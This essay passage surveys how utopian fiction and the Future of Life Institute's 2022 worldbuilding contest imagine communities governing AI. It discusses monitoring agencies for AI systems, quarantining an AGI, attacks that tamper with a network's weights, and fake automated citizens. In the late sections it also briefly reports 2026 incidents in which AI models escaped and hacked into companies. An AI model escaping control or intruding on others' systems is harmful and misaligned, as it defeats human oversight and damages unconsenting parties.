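Emrys's *A Half-Built Garden* (2022) describes much more fully how a community might use AI to govern itself. By 2083, people have organised much of the world around river basins, or watersheds, and are slowly repairing the climate. National governments survive but are weaker, and the defeated corporations have retreated to artificial islands. Judy Wallach-Stevens, who monitors water quality for the Chesapeake Bay network, goes out one night to check a pollution alarm and finds an alien spaceship. The aliens, called Ringers, believe that every technological species destroys its home planet, and they have come to take humanity away, by force if necessary.

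The watersheds govern themselves through "dandelion networks", which the novelist Cory Doctorow describes on Pluralistic as message boards filtered by machine learning and accountable to their users. Anyone in the network can open a thread on a problem, and others comment, argue and vote. Sensors supply the data, and Farrell (2022) notes in *The democratic theory of "A Half-Built Garden"* that the network measures nearly everything it can, from river chemistry to trade routes.

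Emrys gives membership to those who cause a problem as well as those it affects. Once the spaceship's emissions reach the river, the Ringers gain a right to see the data and a duty to help clean up. Banks had a similar rule for local votes in the Culture, but based it only on whom a decision would affect.

The algorithms then adjust the weight of each contribution, giving more to people with a record of expertise in the subject. They also correct for habits of mind that the network's founders distrusted, such as reluctance to admit a mistake and the pull of short-term goals, and add arguments for interests that the people in the thread might neglect. One program "would advocate for the river", while another raises how neighbours depend on one another. The river's program does the job of Piercy's Earth Advocate, but the role doesn't depend on someone dreaming about it first.

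Suppose a workshop upstream wants to use a new solvent. Its owner opens a thread, chemists post what they know about the solvent's toxicity, and the river's program reports how similar spills affected the fish. Sixty people support the plan and forty oppose it. If fifteen of the opponents are water chemists and each counts three times, the opponents win by 70 to 60. Emrys gives no formula, and these numbers are invented, but any system that gives experts extra weight needs a multiplier, and whoever sets it will decide the close cases.

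Reviewers disagree about what the weights apply to. Thornton (2024), in *A Half-Built Garden by Ruthanna Emrys*, writes that expertise and shared values give weight to people's suggestions as the network works towards consensus. Bookishly Jewish's *A Half Built Garden* says the weights apply to votes, and calls the arrangement "a hard no". The difference matters because multiplying an expert's vote gives up political equality, at least for the question being decided, whereas everyone is still free to ignore an expert's comment placed at the top of a thread.

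Emrys defends her algorithms by arguing that every forum already has a bias, whether or not anyone chose it. Facebook's ranking of posts favours whatever keeps people on the site. She told BookPage that her algorithms "deliberately build in biases that we want". The scholar Anja Lind drew the same lesson in a 2025 talk. According to the summary in TU Dresden's *(Re)configuring the Network Utopia* (2025), earlier utopias such as *The Dispossessed* called for free and open communication, but when the internet delivered it, the results were "anything but utopian". Lind credits Emrys with consciously designing for bias instead of trying to avoid it.

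This is persuasive up to a point. A declared bias is easier to challenge than a hidden one, but only if people have some way to revisit the values built into the network. The novel is told from the point of view of a contented user, decades after the founders wrote the rules, so we learn little about how a new generation would change them.

People connect to the network through implants or worn devices that let them feel the state of the river and the mood of a debate. In a passage quoted in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, Judy's equipment senses what she wants and changes from text and numbers to pictures and textures. This raises a further difficulty, because two neighbours with different temperaments could unknowingly come away from the same thread with different impressions of it.

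### When the network fails

During the talks with the Ringers, an attack on the software makes the network unstable and then untrustworthy. A network that keeps ranking comments and counting votes after somebody has altered the weights is worse than one that breaks down completely, because its decisions still look legitimate. People who have learned to let the system correct their biases may also be slow to suspect it. The reviewer at Bookishly Jewish spent many chapters wondering why nobody in the book had suspected the network.

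An attacker could distort a community's decisions without touching the algorithms. In an essay for the Olaf Stapledon Centre for Speculative Futures (2021), the novelist Ken Liu warned that language models would let automated campaigners pass as real citizens. Much cruder fakes had already corrupted public consultations by then. The sensors in Emrys's novel can expose a false claim about the river, but they can't show whether the five hundred people who say they are worried about it exist.

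With the computers unavailable, a human mediator leads the people and the Ringers through the process. The participants must sit through insults, say what they value and ask whether the other side values it too. *Review of A Half-Built Garden* (Brett, 2024) quotes the central argument. A Ringer says many of them believe "you have to drag people out of a burning building", whether or not they love it. Judy's co-parent Athëo agrees that the Earth is burning but says its people are getting the fire under control, and asks the Ringers to treat them "as adults who can calculate our own risk".

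Judy adds that both sides want to survive, and that humans have now developed a technology for identifying their values and acting on them consistently. This makes the network part of the evidence in the dispute, because the Ringers have never met a species that changed its behavior in time and need some reason to believe that humans are different. The two sides reach a shared decision without the technology Judy praised.

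The fallback works because the people involved have argued this way for years and are few enough to fit in one room. The real Chesapeake watershed has more than 18 million inhabitants. A network of that size could survive a long failure only if people in hundreds of towns could run meetings without it, which would be worth practising.

Emrys explains in *My Favorite Bit* that she based the idea partly on the US Environmental Protection Agency's work with crowdsourced sensors that track runoff. She told BookPage that 80% of the technology for the networks already exists. Her estimate is believable for the sensors and message boards, and a language model can now turn a river's data into a fluent argument. The remaining fifth includes deciding what goals to give the river's program. Farrell, a political scientist, likes the design because it begins with practical problems and with people as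 they are, but he does not know how easily anyone could build it.

### Defence, idlers, medicine and dissent

The two novels from the 1970s describe force most openly. Callenbach's Ecotopians deter the United States by claiming to have hidden nuclear mines in its eastern cities, a threat that seems at odds with their care for the environment. In Piercy's future, villagers take turns fighting the remnants of the old order, who hold out in Antarctica and in space, and one of the most appealing characters dies at the front. The later books are gentler. Panga has no enemies, and the watersheds won their struggle with the corporations before Emrys's story begins. Farrell notes that Emrys does not describe the revolution in detail, though it would be useful to know how communities that relied on message boards defeated opponents with armies.

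A community also has to deal with members who take more than they give. Ecotopians can live on a basic guarantee if they don't mind being poor. Mattapoisett asks people who won't do their share to leave, and some of them drift from village to village. On Panga, people thank one another with digital credits called pebs. If someone's balance falls very low, the neighbours ask what is wrong, because they assume that a person who gives nothing probably needs help. Emrys's network shows the labour behind every ingredient of a meal, so it could presumably show who had not done any. That would make cheating difficult, as village gossip would, but the network would also keep a record.

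Small communities are less well suited to medicine. Callenbach provided universal care through small local hospitals and divided research among many small institutes, but some research can't be divided this way. A trial of a treatment for a rare disease may need patients from several countries. Le Guin was frank about the drawbacks of living simply. Her Kesh suffer from inherited diseases caused by industrial-age poisons, and their healers can care for the sick but can't cure them. She evidently thought their life a good one all the same, though a parent in the Valley might have asked the Exchange for a research programme on these diseases.

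Solarpunk writers usually defend a dissenter's right to use less technology. In *Evolution Takes Love*, a study of the early anthologies, Schuller (2019) finds that their writers treat a pastoral life as a personal choice, not a duty. Someone who wants more technology than the neighbours will allow is harder to accommodate. A hermit can give up electricity without affecting anyone else, but an inventor can't sell an appliance that fails the repair panel, even to willing customers.

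Several of the novels deal with deep disagreement by separating people. Many Black Ecotopians live in self-governing districts known as Soul City, and Callenbach presents the separation as their own wish. When the Condor leave the Valley, some Kesh who admire them go too. Piercy's villagers try to make peace between a violent offender and the victim after a first serious crime, but they execute repeat offenders because they are unwilling to guard prisoners or live in fear.

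Emrys treats her dissenters more fairly than most writers do. Judy visits Zealand, one of the corporate islands. In a passage quoted in *The Politics of Alien Contact* (Carroll, 2022), she describes the islanders as descendants of people who had "prioritized fleeing apocalypse over creating community to stop it". Yet the islanders have their own reasons to resent the watersheds, and a playful culture in which gender is a costume that people change for work and take off at home. Emrys told BookPage that she would enjoy a holiday there. The reviewer at Bookishly Jewish, who would not trust the network with a vote, found the islanders' approach to gender more liberating than the watersheds' badges and pronouns.

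### Solarpunk stories about AI

Few of these books deal with the kind of AI that now exists. *Always Coming Home* and the *Monk and Robot* stories are about machines that want to live apart from people. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) found the short stories of the previous decade "curiously slow, even reluctant" to reflect the rise of machine learning, and pointed out that people make decisions at every stage of building, selling and regulating such systems. A solarpunk community would want to take part in those decisions.

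"A Charm to Keep the Evil Eye Away from Your Campervan", by Christopher Muscato, a historian who teaches at the University of Northern Colorado, won a contest run by the digital rights group Fight for the Future. In the story, people like AI-driven vehicles because they offer an efficient way to travel in a damaged climate. Then companies and the state start using the vehicles for surveillance. Owners can't prevent this by fixing their own vans, because only the manufacturer may repair them. Nomads see the danger first, since a system that tracks movement most affects people who are always moving. They share what they know and resist together.

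Muscato explains the politics in Speculative Friction's *Collective Bargaining Through Code*. His model is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. In his account, they objected to employers who used machinery to produce more while paying workers less, not to machinery itself. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described their movement as a kind of collective bargaining by riot. Muscato would like people to bargain over AI in the same spirit, accepting it on stated terms about how it may operate and who may control it.

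Bargaining is for people who do not yet have the power to refuse a technology, whereas Callenbach's panel and Emrys's network both assume that the community already has it. The Luddites' example also shows that bargaining can fail. They understood their situation well, but Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent in troops, and the Luddites lost.

Muscato's other remedy is to let people open machines, learn how they work and tinker with them, and he points to the farmers around him as natural inventors. He admits that even with the parts in front of him, he would not know how to mend his own phone. AI makes this problem worse, because the owner of a self-driving van might have all its code and every number in its model and still be unable to tell why it turned left. Ecotopia's ten panellists would have to reject the van. A community that wanted it anyway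 would need something more like Emrys's weighted experts, and would then face her problem of who sets the weights.

Muscato has also written happier stories, including one in which an AI steers a forest on treads towards good weather. He would like to see AI that helps travelling communities share energy and forecast storms, and that isn't trained on data taken from artists without permission. A. E. Marling's *Neon Riders*, which Ulibarri chose in her interview with Bishop, is set in a future San Francisco where an AI helps the residents but does not run the city. Its characters mend bicycles, harvest water from fog, and seem to regard the AI as another useful neighbour.

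In *Shifting AI Narrative*, Serbanescu and Schuller recommend such stories to design teachers as a counterweight to fiction in which AI is harmful (72% of works about AI, according to Hudson, Finn and Wylie). Their main example is the film *The Wild Robot* (2024), in which a robot, Roz, washes up on an island, learns from the animals and comes to belong among them. The film makes a good case for picturing AI as something other than a conqueror. It shows less about government, because Roz happens to be kind and the animals never have to decide what to do about a robot that isn't. They depend on the AI's goodwill, as Banks's humans do, but have fewer chances to vote.

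### Green decoration and small places

Solarpunk writers themselves make the most familiar complaint about the genre, that it can amount to little more than pictures of towers with trees on them. Ulibarri warns that focusing only on clean technology can lead to injustice and greenwashing. Schuller traces the genre's politics to the anarchist Murray Bookchin, who argued that ecological problems begin as social ones and called a green technocracy "hierarchy draped in green garments". Muscato based his campervan story on the same fear, that governments and companies will use the climate crisis as an excuse for control.

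Reviewing the Brazilian writer Renan Bernardo's collection *Different Kinds of Defiance* for Strange Horizons, M. L. Clark writes that solarpunk magazines often present elaborate technology as good for the world so long as it helps a few characters to bond. In one of Bernardo's stories, a dead researcher had hoped to use machine learning to manage a community's generators, and the focus on the grief of the person who loved her leaves little room to ask what resources the computing would need. Clark finds the collection as a whole better balanced, because people matter more than devices in other stories.

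Current Affairs makes a similar criticism of Chambers, calling her work "more self-care than radical utopian literature", but defends her by arguing that a gentle and popular book makes a useful propaganda tool. This may be true, but it depends on how readers respond, and a book can comfort people without persuading them to join a cause.

The complaint does not fit Emrys, whose critics think she has too much faith in a particular kind of politics. Salon Futura's review *A Half-Built Garden* (2022) objects that consensus has in practice let small, determined groups take over organisations, and that mass voting lets a majority strip a minority of its rights. These dangers call for opposite remedies, because a veto that protects a minority also helps a faction that wants to block everything. Emrys's programs argue for neglected interests in discussion threads, but that creates no enforceable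 rights, and a minority might prefer the protection of a constitution and a judge.

A leading chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars and relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, so no village could build one. One solution in the novels is to need fewer chips. On Panga, each person receives one computer, which lasts a lifetime and then goes to someone else. In Emrys's novel, the watersheds still trade with the exiled corporations, which go on developing products to sell. Both solutions are reasonable, but the second leaves the watersheds dependent on the people they overthrew, and a hardware supplier has many opportunities to tamper with a network.

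In Kim Stanley Robinson's *Pacific Edge* (1990), residents of the California town of El Modena argue about zoning and water. They can concentrate on these local questions because laws made far above the town level have limited how large a company may grow. Those laws still need enforcing, since one local medical firm turns out to have hidden ties to a much bigger business, but the town does not have to restrain the world's corporations on its own. Emrys's watersheds similarly belong to a federation that divides up the carbon each may emit. Such a federation could also ration computing power, at least among its members.

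The small community's greatest weakness is that the corporations are not members. Refusing a dangerous AI model does not protect a town from one that somebody runs elsewhere. In the incidents Finn described, models escaped and hacked into companies that had no vote on whether anyone should build those models. Ulibarri answers doubts about scale by saying that climate change needs "a thousand smaller solutions working together", and that even a small pocket of something better makes a great difference to the people in it. This is a good answer for the climate, because every town that cuts its emissions helps a little whatever the others do. But a dangerous model that one town runs may still harm the 999 that refused it.

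## Futures with advanced AI written for a contest

Banks and Emrys both began their stories after the good society was in place. Utopian writers often do this because a settled society is easier to describe than the years of bargaining and luck that produced it. But if the good society is still to come, a reader most needs to know about those years. Topos Institute's *Plausible fiction* (2024) proposes a kind of story that would cover them by starting in the present, ending in a good future and staying plausible throughout.

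The Future of Life Institute had already asked for such stories in 2022, when it ran a worldbuilding contest for futures that include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Entrants had to account for the years leading up to their imagined world, whereas a trailer for the XPRIZE film competition can begin with the finished world.

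### What the entrants had to write

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists the ground rules for a world set in 2045. AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time. The United States, the European Union and China maintain a steady, if uneasy, balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

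Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year. The judges marked down timelines with gaps and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years. Teams also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045, and made a piece of art, music or video. Finally, they answered 13 questions, most in under 250 words, including how their world had avoided an AI arms race and how it kept AGI under control.

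The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 members in 44 countries, and the Future of Life Institute chose 20 finalists. Mako Yass's "To Light" won. According to the institute, humanity changes about as completely in this entry as in any other, and its inventions include immortality drugs.

In its launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* (2022), the Future of Life Institute said it fixed a good outcome in advance so that entrants would concentrate on how people might avoid wars and upsets as AGI arrived. It also hoped to find policies worth advocating.

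The yearly statistics were the most useful requirement because they make large, unexplained changes hard to hide. If a novelist wrote that democracy was spreading, few readers would ask how. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), which an entrant posted in full, raises the share of people living in full democracies from 9.2% in 2027 to 35.7% in 2032. More than two billion people would have to gain full democracy in those five years. The events listed for the period include Britain rejoining the EU and Russia joining a club of democracies, but those two countries together have perhaps a tenth of that many people.

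### Who governs in five of the entries

The entries differ most over who could stop a bad decision. In "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, voters and traders share that power. The entry won a second prize, and the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast series about the eight winning worlds, began with it.

The team relied on prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. Americans in the story still elect Congress, but instead of passing laws directly, Congress agrees on an index of how well the country is doing, made up of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders then bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index. If the forecast is good, and the law respects rights and is easy to understand,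 it passes automatically. The economist Robin Hanson devised this system and called it futarchy. The team combined it with liquid democracy, in which citizens can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust.

In the usual design, one market forecasts the index if the law passes and another forecasts it if the law fails. If the prices are 104 and 101, the law passes, and everyone who bet in the second market gets their money back. Whoever chooses the weights in the index has great influence, as in Emrys's network. A subtler problem is that a country is most likely to pass an emergency aid law when it is in trouble, so traders may forecast a low index if the law passes, even if the aid would help. A reader of Wagner's post pointed to Vaintrob's 2021 essay *Issues with Futarchy*, which advises effective altruists not to spend resources promoting the system.

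*FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes an entry by seven Cambridge researchers that also won a second prize. In their world, one AI controls nearly everything. It is called Core Central, a supercomputer buried in Antarctica that directs continental and regional "Cores". Most people deal only with "Avatars", cheerful embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. By 2043 every government has adopted the system, because those that hold out fall behind their neighbours. In 2045 the world is about to vote on becoming a single country.

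A UN agency with about 10,000 human staff, working alongside AIs, checks that the Cores stay faithful to human values. The agency was itself founded by an AI, which is awkward because it has to catch AIs that misbehave. John Burden, one of the team, told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that the agency also has a more basic limit. It can keep a well-behaved system on course, but it "can't be responsible for the initial alignment", meaning giving an AI the right goals to begin with. The team relied instead on a large increase in research funding from the late 2020s and on "intent analysis", a way of reading an AI's plans before it acts. Burden said that nobody yet knew how to build intent analysis.

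Burden preferred a single AGI because two with slightly different aims might fight, with humanity caught in between. That fear is reasonable, but a single AGI leaves dissenters with no other AGI to turn to. When Banks's Culture voted for war, whole habitats could leave and take their own Minds with them. A country that lost faith in Core Central would have to give up the system that runs its hospitals and schools.

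Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, describes World-262 as an activist, left-wing utopia, told partly as a four-page comic, where people chosen by lottery govern and AI lets people communicate with animals. It is evidently "AI for the People" by Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White and J.R. Harris, a third-prize winner that the Future of Life Institute introduced by mentioning its talking animals. Piercy's villagers also fill their planning council by lot. Nobody can buy or campaign for a seat assigned by lottery, but members who know little about a subject depend heavily on their advisers. If those advisers are AIs, whoever builds them has much of the influence that the lottery took away from politicians.

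In "Digital Nations", Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley, a team based in Kenya, imagined people choosing their government by joining online countries that have no territory. The AGIs in this world are "digital persons" modelled on biological brains. People raise them in nurseries, and some later found their own nations. The team also supposed that digital persons might dislike improving themselves or might think only up to a fixed speed, either of which would keep them from far surpassing humans.

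Tuvalu, a Pacific state threatened by rising seas, announced that it would "go virtual" months after the team had written this into its entry, which delighted the Future of Life Institute. Tuvalu plans to copy its islands digitally and remain a state if the sea covers them, which differs from creating a country that strangers can join. A member of a digital nation who lives in Nairobi would still need Kenya's police, roads and power stations, and Kenya's government could still tax or arrest her.

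"Hall of Mirrors", by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, is set in a world where hardly anyone governs. DeepMind has built the only AGI, Siren, and keeps it in strict quarantine. People are screened before they may hear its music and monitored afterwards. Weaker AI tools have spread everywhere and enclose people in separate versions of reality. In the United States, only Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything large, and kidnapping gangs keep the best records of who is rich. Medicine, therapy and food are better than today and nearly everyone lives comfortably, but Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that hundreds of millions of its people are probably trapped in pornographic universes controlled by AI. The story won a third prize for an aspirational future, which suggests that entrants and judges could interpret "not dystopian" very loosely.

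### One timeline, step by step

A full timeline has at least 48 events. If each were 95% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all of them happening would be about 9%. It would therefore be unfair to read an entry as a forecast, and the institute told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction. It is more useful to look for the event that the happy ending requires.

*Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (Wagner, 2022) describes an unusually explicit path to "Peace Through Prophecy". It begins with a Chinese campaign in 2024 to automate the work of local governments. Some provinces go further and use AI to set certain tax rates, or combine it with prediction markets. These provinces grow faster, and their rivals copy them. Each reform makes the next one easier, since a city that already trusts a prediction market can use it to choose a voting system.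 By the 2030s, most of the world has experimental institutions of this sort.

Governments then start to nationalise AI laboratories but still neglect alignment. The "Flash Crash War" happens in 2038. AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres, and then to each other, by recommending a more aggressive stance. For about a day, China and the United States each believe the other is invading. High-level talks end the crisis.

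Two years later, the powers sign the Delhi Accords. They merge the leading laboratories into one Alignment Project, control chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research and cap the pace of economic growth. Companies and individuals can still use AI up to roughly human level, but the hardware and code stay locked away. Researchers discover designs for truly superhuman AI only a few years later.

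Wagner mainly credits the reforms, which give governments the good sense to see the danger. But the ending depends more directly on two countries pooling the most powerful technology they own between 2038 and 2040, just after they expected to fight each other. Good institutions do not guarantee this, since a government with excellent forecasts might use them to win the race. Wagner answers that the future would look so strange that nobody could tell who the winners would be. He compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The comparison is weaker if one country's laboratories are a year ahead, because that country knows quite a lot about its place.

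People rarely give up power without a fright, and the institute had forbidden catastrophes, so entrants who wanted to explain a change of heart used near misses. The scare also had to come at the right time and be large enough to change something without breaking the contest's rules. The Cambridge team used several scares about runaway AI to get alignment research started in its entry. In dw2's timeline, riots, an engineered virus, an exchange of missiles and two cyber wars are each followed by a firmer resolve to co-operate.

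Confidence that the other side cannot cheat might be a better reason to co-operate. In *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), a network of narrow AIs watches for dangerous technology everywhere, and a group of 90 democracies uses sanctions to shut down anyone who breaks the rules. The public accepts the surveillance after demonstrations that the software is "inherently trustworthy". This arrangement is more concrete than the Delhi Accords' good will, but in the story the public comes to trust the system largely because it deserves trust. Real surveillance systems have seldom been trusted or deserved trust.

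### Playing on easy mode

Before anyone had entered the contest, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, criticized it in the comments on the launch post. He accepted that the futures should be good, but objected that entrants would make them good by changing facts that nobody controls, such as how hard alignment is or how quickly AI improves. He compared it to a hypothetical contest in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective. A government that based its policy on those stories might have imposed lockdowns that were harsh enough to do harm but too weak to stop the disease.

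Kokotajlo proposed starting from a realistic world and having the characters do difficult things in it. In his view, a story could depend on an unlikely treaty, since people can try to get one signed, but not on AI that happens to be easy to control. An organiser agreed that good outcomes are more interesting when people bring them about than when they happen by luck.

Wagner, by then a finalist, returned to the discussion and admitted that he had partly played on what Kokotajlo called "easy mode". His story had made the spread of prediction markets look effortless, when it was unlikely and would take many people a lot of work. He hoped the story might motivate some of that work. He also warned readers not to cite it as evidence that alignment would happen on its own.

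Wagner's error is the more forgivable kind by Kokotajlo's test, because people can at least choose to adopt prediction markets. Wagner thought that many of the other finalists were surprisingly gloomy about large corporations and the climate, and that they did not seem to realise alignment was hard. The contest's format may have encouraged them to overlook the difficulty, since entrants had 250 words to explain how their world kept AGI safe, the same number they had to explain how people in 2045 find fulfilment.

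Other commenters thought the ground rules contradicted one another. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so could not believe in a world where the great powers were still in balance five years after AGI arrived. An organiser replied that the institute wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", and that changing one thing at a time made it easier to think about. That is a sensible way to teach worldbuilding, but it means entrants start with an assumed answer to one of the hardest questions about AGI, which is whether the first country or company to build it would dominate the rest.

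Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story "Hall of Mirrors" and for people to handle it carefully enough to have a real chance of survival. He expected humanity to survive because AGI would come much more slowly than in the story. He also gave his imagined society a more than 70% chance of falling apart before 2045. Vassar and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast AI would advance, but both thought a story had to be heavily contrived for AGI to arrive safely within the contest's limits.

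### The timelines in late 2026

Nearly five years after the contest, these entrants seem to have expected AI to advance more slowly than it has and politics to change faster. dw2 expected an AI to pass the Turing test convincingly in 2033. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that people who chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. dw2's prediction about music was closer. The timeline has a song written entirely by AI topping the charts in 2026, and in November 2025 an AI-generated country song led a Billboard chart, though only the one for country downloads.

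Mathematics has moved even faster. dw2 imagined an AI making a great mathematical discovery in 2031, and Vassar said that in his imagined 2045 only Siren could do important original mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

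The society in "Hall of Mirrors" is safe because there is a wide gap between the tools everyone uses and the one dangerous machine, which is kept in quarantine. If tools on general sale can do original research, there is no single machine to quarantine, and that is a more serious problem for the story than a wrong date. *World Building Contest*, one unnamed person's planning notes, assumed that someone would announce AGI in late 2026. That now looks less odd than dw2's decision to have the last prominent sceptic concede ten years later.

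Most of the imagined political events have not happened. No group of leading democracies has replaced the G7, which dw2 imagined happening in 2023. An imagined cyber war between Iran and Israel in 2024 was supposed to lead to international commitments against another. Instead, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that an AI-enabled system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

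The first step in Wagner's story nearly came true. Chinese cities began using the DeepSeek model for government paperwork in early 2025, a year later than in the story. But no country now passes laws based on market forecasts, and Wagner had written that better governance might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030. In his story, 14 years of reform came before the great scare. The real scare came in 2026, with the escapes that Finn described, and governments had to respond with the institutions they already had. By 4 December, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Wagner gave his governments two years to reach the Delhi Accords, so it is too early to say that real ones have failed, but they started with far less reform behind them.

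### How *The Ministry for the Future* gets there

Wagner recommended the Cambridge team's entry to people who like UN reports or Kim Stanley Robinson novels. Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) is the obvious comparison for the whole contest, because nearly all of the novel is about the transition. Its opening chapter, in which a heat wave in India kills some 20 million people, would probably have broken the contest's rules.

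The ministry of the title is a small agency in Zurich that a UN climate conference sets up to defend the interests of future generations. It has almost no power. Its head, Mary Murphy, decides that central bankers do, and tries to persuade them to issue a "carbon coin". Anyone who keeps a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air for a century, by capturing it or by leaving the fuel in the ground, would earn one coin. The central banks would guarantee that the coins gain value over time, so an oil-producing state could make more money by not drilling.

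The bankers refuse, telling Murphy that their job is to keep prices stable and that saving the world is someone else's. They agree only much later, after more disasters and a campaign of sabotage in which unknown attackers bring down dozens of passenger jets in one day. Murphy learns that her ministry has a secret wing, and Robinson leaves unclear how much it has done.

None of the contest entries has a refusal quite like that one. Wagner's superpowers see the danger and sign an agreement, and dw2's new generation of leaders resolves to do better. Robinson shows who refuses, what reason they give, what it would take to change their minds and who gets paid. This detail makes his future easier to dispute. An economist can object that the coins would cause inflation, and a pacifist that murder may have contributed to the good outcome.

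Robinson's novel had more room than the contest entries, at over 500 pages, and an easier problem in one respect. A government can survey an oil field and pay its owner to leave the oil in the ground. If it paid AI companies for each dangerous model they did not train, they would claim payment for models they had never planned. Robinson was no better than the contestants at predicting politics. His ministry is supposed to start work by January 2025, but the real climate conference held two months earlier created no such body.

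### Scenarios without a required ending

The institute continued to commission visions of the future. In 2025 it ran a course that taught worldbuilding and backcasting, or working backwards from a desired future. On 12 August 2025 it published "Tomorrow's AI", a website with 13 interactive scenarios of how advanced AI could change the world "for better or worse". The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* says that readers should form their own views about which paths to pursue.

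Allowing bad endings partly answers Kokotajlo's objection. When every story has to end well, a reader cannot tell whether the treaty in the middle led to the good ending or the author simply made AI easy to control. If two scenarios begin alike and only one ends badly, the reader can look for the decision that led to the different endings. The drawback is that the scenarios are the institute's own project, whereas the contest collected ideas from hundreds of people, including a Kenyan team that thought about nationhood quite differently from the researchers in Cambridge.

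The institute's page also lists "AI Pathways", a Foresight Institute project from the same month. One of its futures is built on "Tool AI", advanced but controllable systems that speed up progress without replacing anyone. Anthony Aguirre, who helped present the contest in 2022, has since argued in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their builders. A team that agreed with him could have locked its AGI away, as Vassar's did, but the ground rules did not allow a future in which people chose never to build one.

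## The case for giving the public good futures to aim at

The Future of Life Institute required happy endings from its contestants because its staff believe that a society needs a picture of a good future before it can work towards one. This view is much older than AI. The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak developed its most ambitious version in the 1950s. Neal Stephenson adapted it for engineers in 2011, and in 2026 he helped judge the Future Vision XPRIZE, the largest attempt so far to put it into practice.

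### Polak's images of the future

Polak set out the thesis in *The Image of the Future*, published in Dutch in 1955 and in English in 1961. He surveyed Western thought from antiquity to his own day and concluded that a culture's images of its future rise and fall before the culture itself or along with it. As long as the image is positive, he wrote, "the flower of culture is in full bloom". He thought post-war Europe had almost stopped producing positive images, and he feared for its survival as a civilisation.

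In Polak's account, an image of the future has power because it directs effort. People who share a vivid picture of what is coming will make sacrifices for it and turn down choices that lead elsewhere. The masons who laid the foundations of a medieval cathedral knew they would not live to see the spire, but they and their bishop agreed on what they were building.

Polak also separated two kinds of optimism. "Essence optimism" is the belief that the world is heading somewhere good, and "influence optimism" is the belief that people can change where it is heading. Someone who has only essence optimism can just wait. A film in which machines make everyone happy might therefore persuade viewers that things will turn out well but give them nothing to do.

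The thesis is weakest on cause and effect. Rich and confident societies may produce cheerful images because they are already doing well, and Polak's claim that images rise before a culture "or along with it" does not rule this out. His evidence came mostly from prophets and philosophers, who may not have pictured the future as most people around them did. Hopeful images can also flourish in bad times, as the American utopias of the 1890s did.

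Elise Boulding, the peace researcher who translated Polak into English, wanted to apply his thesis as well as debate it. In the 1980s she helped run workshops in which people imagined a world thirty years ahead that had got rid of its weapons. They described its institutions in detail, then worked backwards to ask what must have happened in each decade, a method called backcasting. Participants invented the image of the future themselves instead of receiving it from a novelist.

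### Stephenson's hieroglyphs

Stephenson's worry was narrower: he feared that the United States could no longer "get big things done". In "Innovation Starvation" (2011), he recalled watching the Gemini space missions as a small child and the last Space Shuttle launch at 51. He partly blamed caution, and described a scene he expected office workers to recognise, in which engineers think of a promising idea and a colleague finds online that somebody has already tried it. If it failed, no manager will risk money on it again, and if it succeeded, a competitor holds the patent. When Stephenson raised the problem at a conference, Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, told him that science fiction writers were the ones who had been "slacking off".

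The essay offers two theories of how science fiction could help. The first is that it inspires young people to become scientists and engineers. The second, which Stephenson found more interesting, is that a good story can give everyone in a large laboratory the same complete picture of the finished thing and of the world that uses it. Such a laboratory employs hundreds of people who each understand a small part of the problem, and managers struggle to co-ordinate them by email and slide presentation. Stephenson called such shared pictures hieroglyphs because everyone agrees on what they mean. He took the term from Jim Karkanias of Microsoft Research. His examples were Asimov's robots, Robert Heinlein's rocket ships and William Gibson's cyberspace.

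Project Hieroglyph put this into practice. Crow's university housed it in a new Center for Science and the Imagination under Ed Finn, and in 2014 Finn and Kathryn Cramer published an anthology, *Hieroglyph*. Stephenson asked contributors to avoid hackers, hyperspace and holocausts, and to write about things a young engineer could hope to build within one career. For his own story, he worked with the structural engineer Keith Hjelmstad on the design of a steel tower twenty kilometres high.

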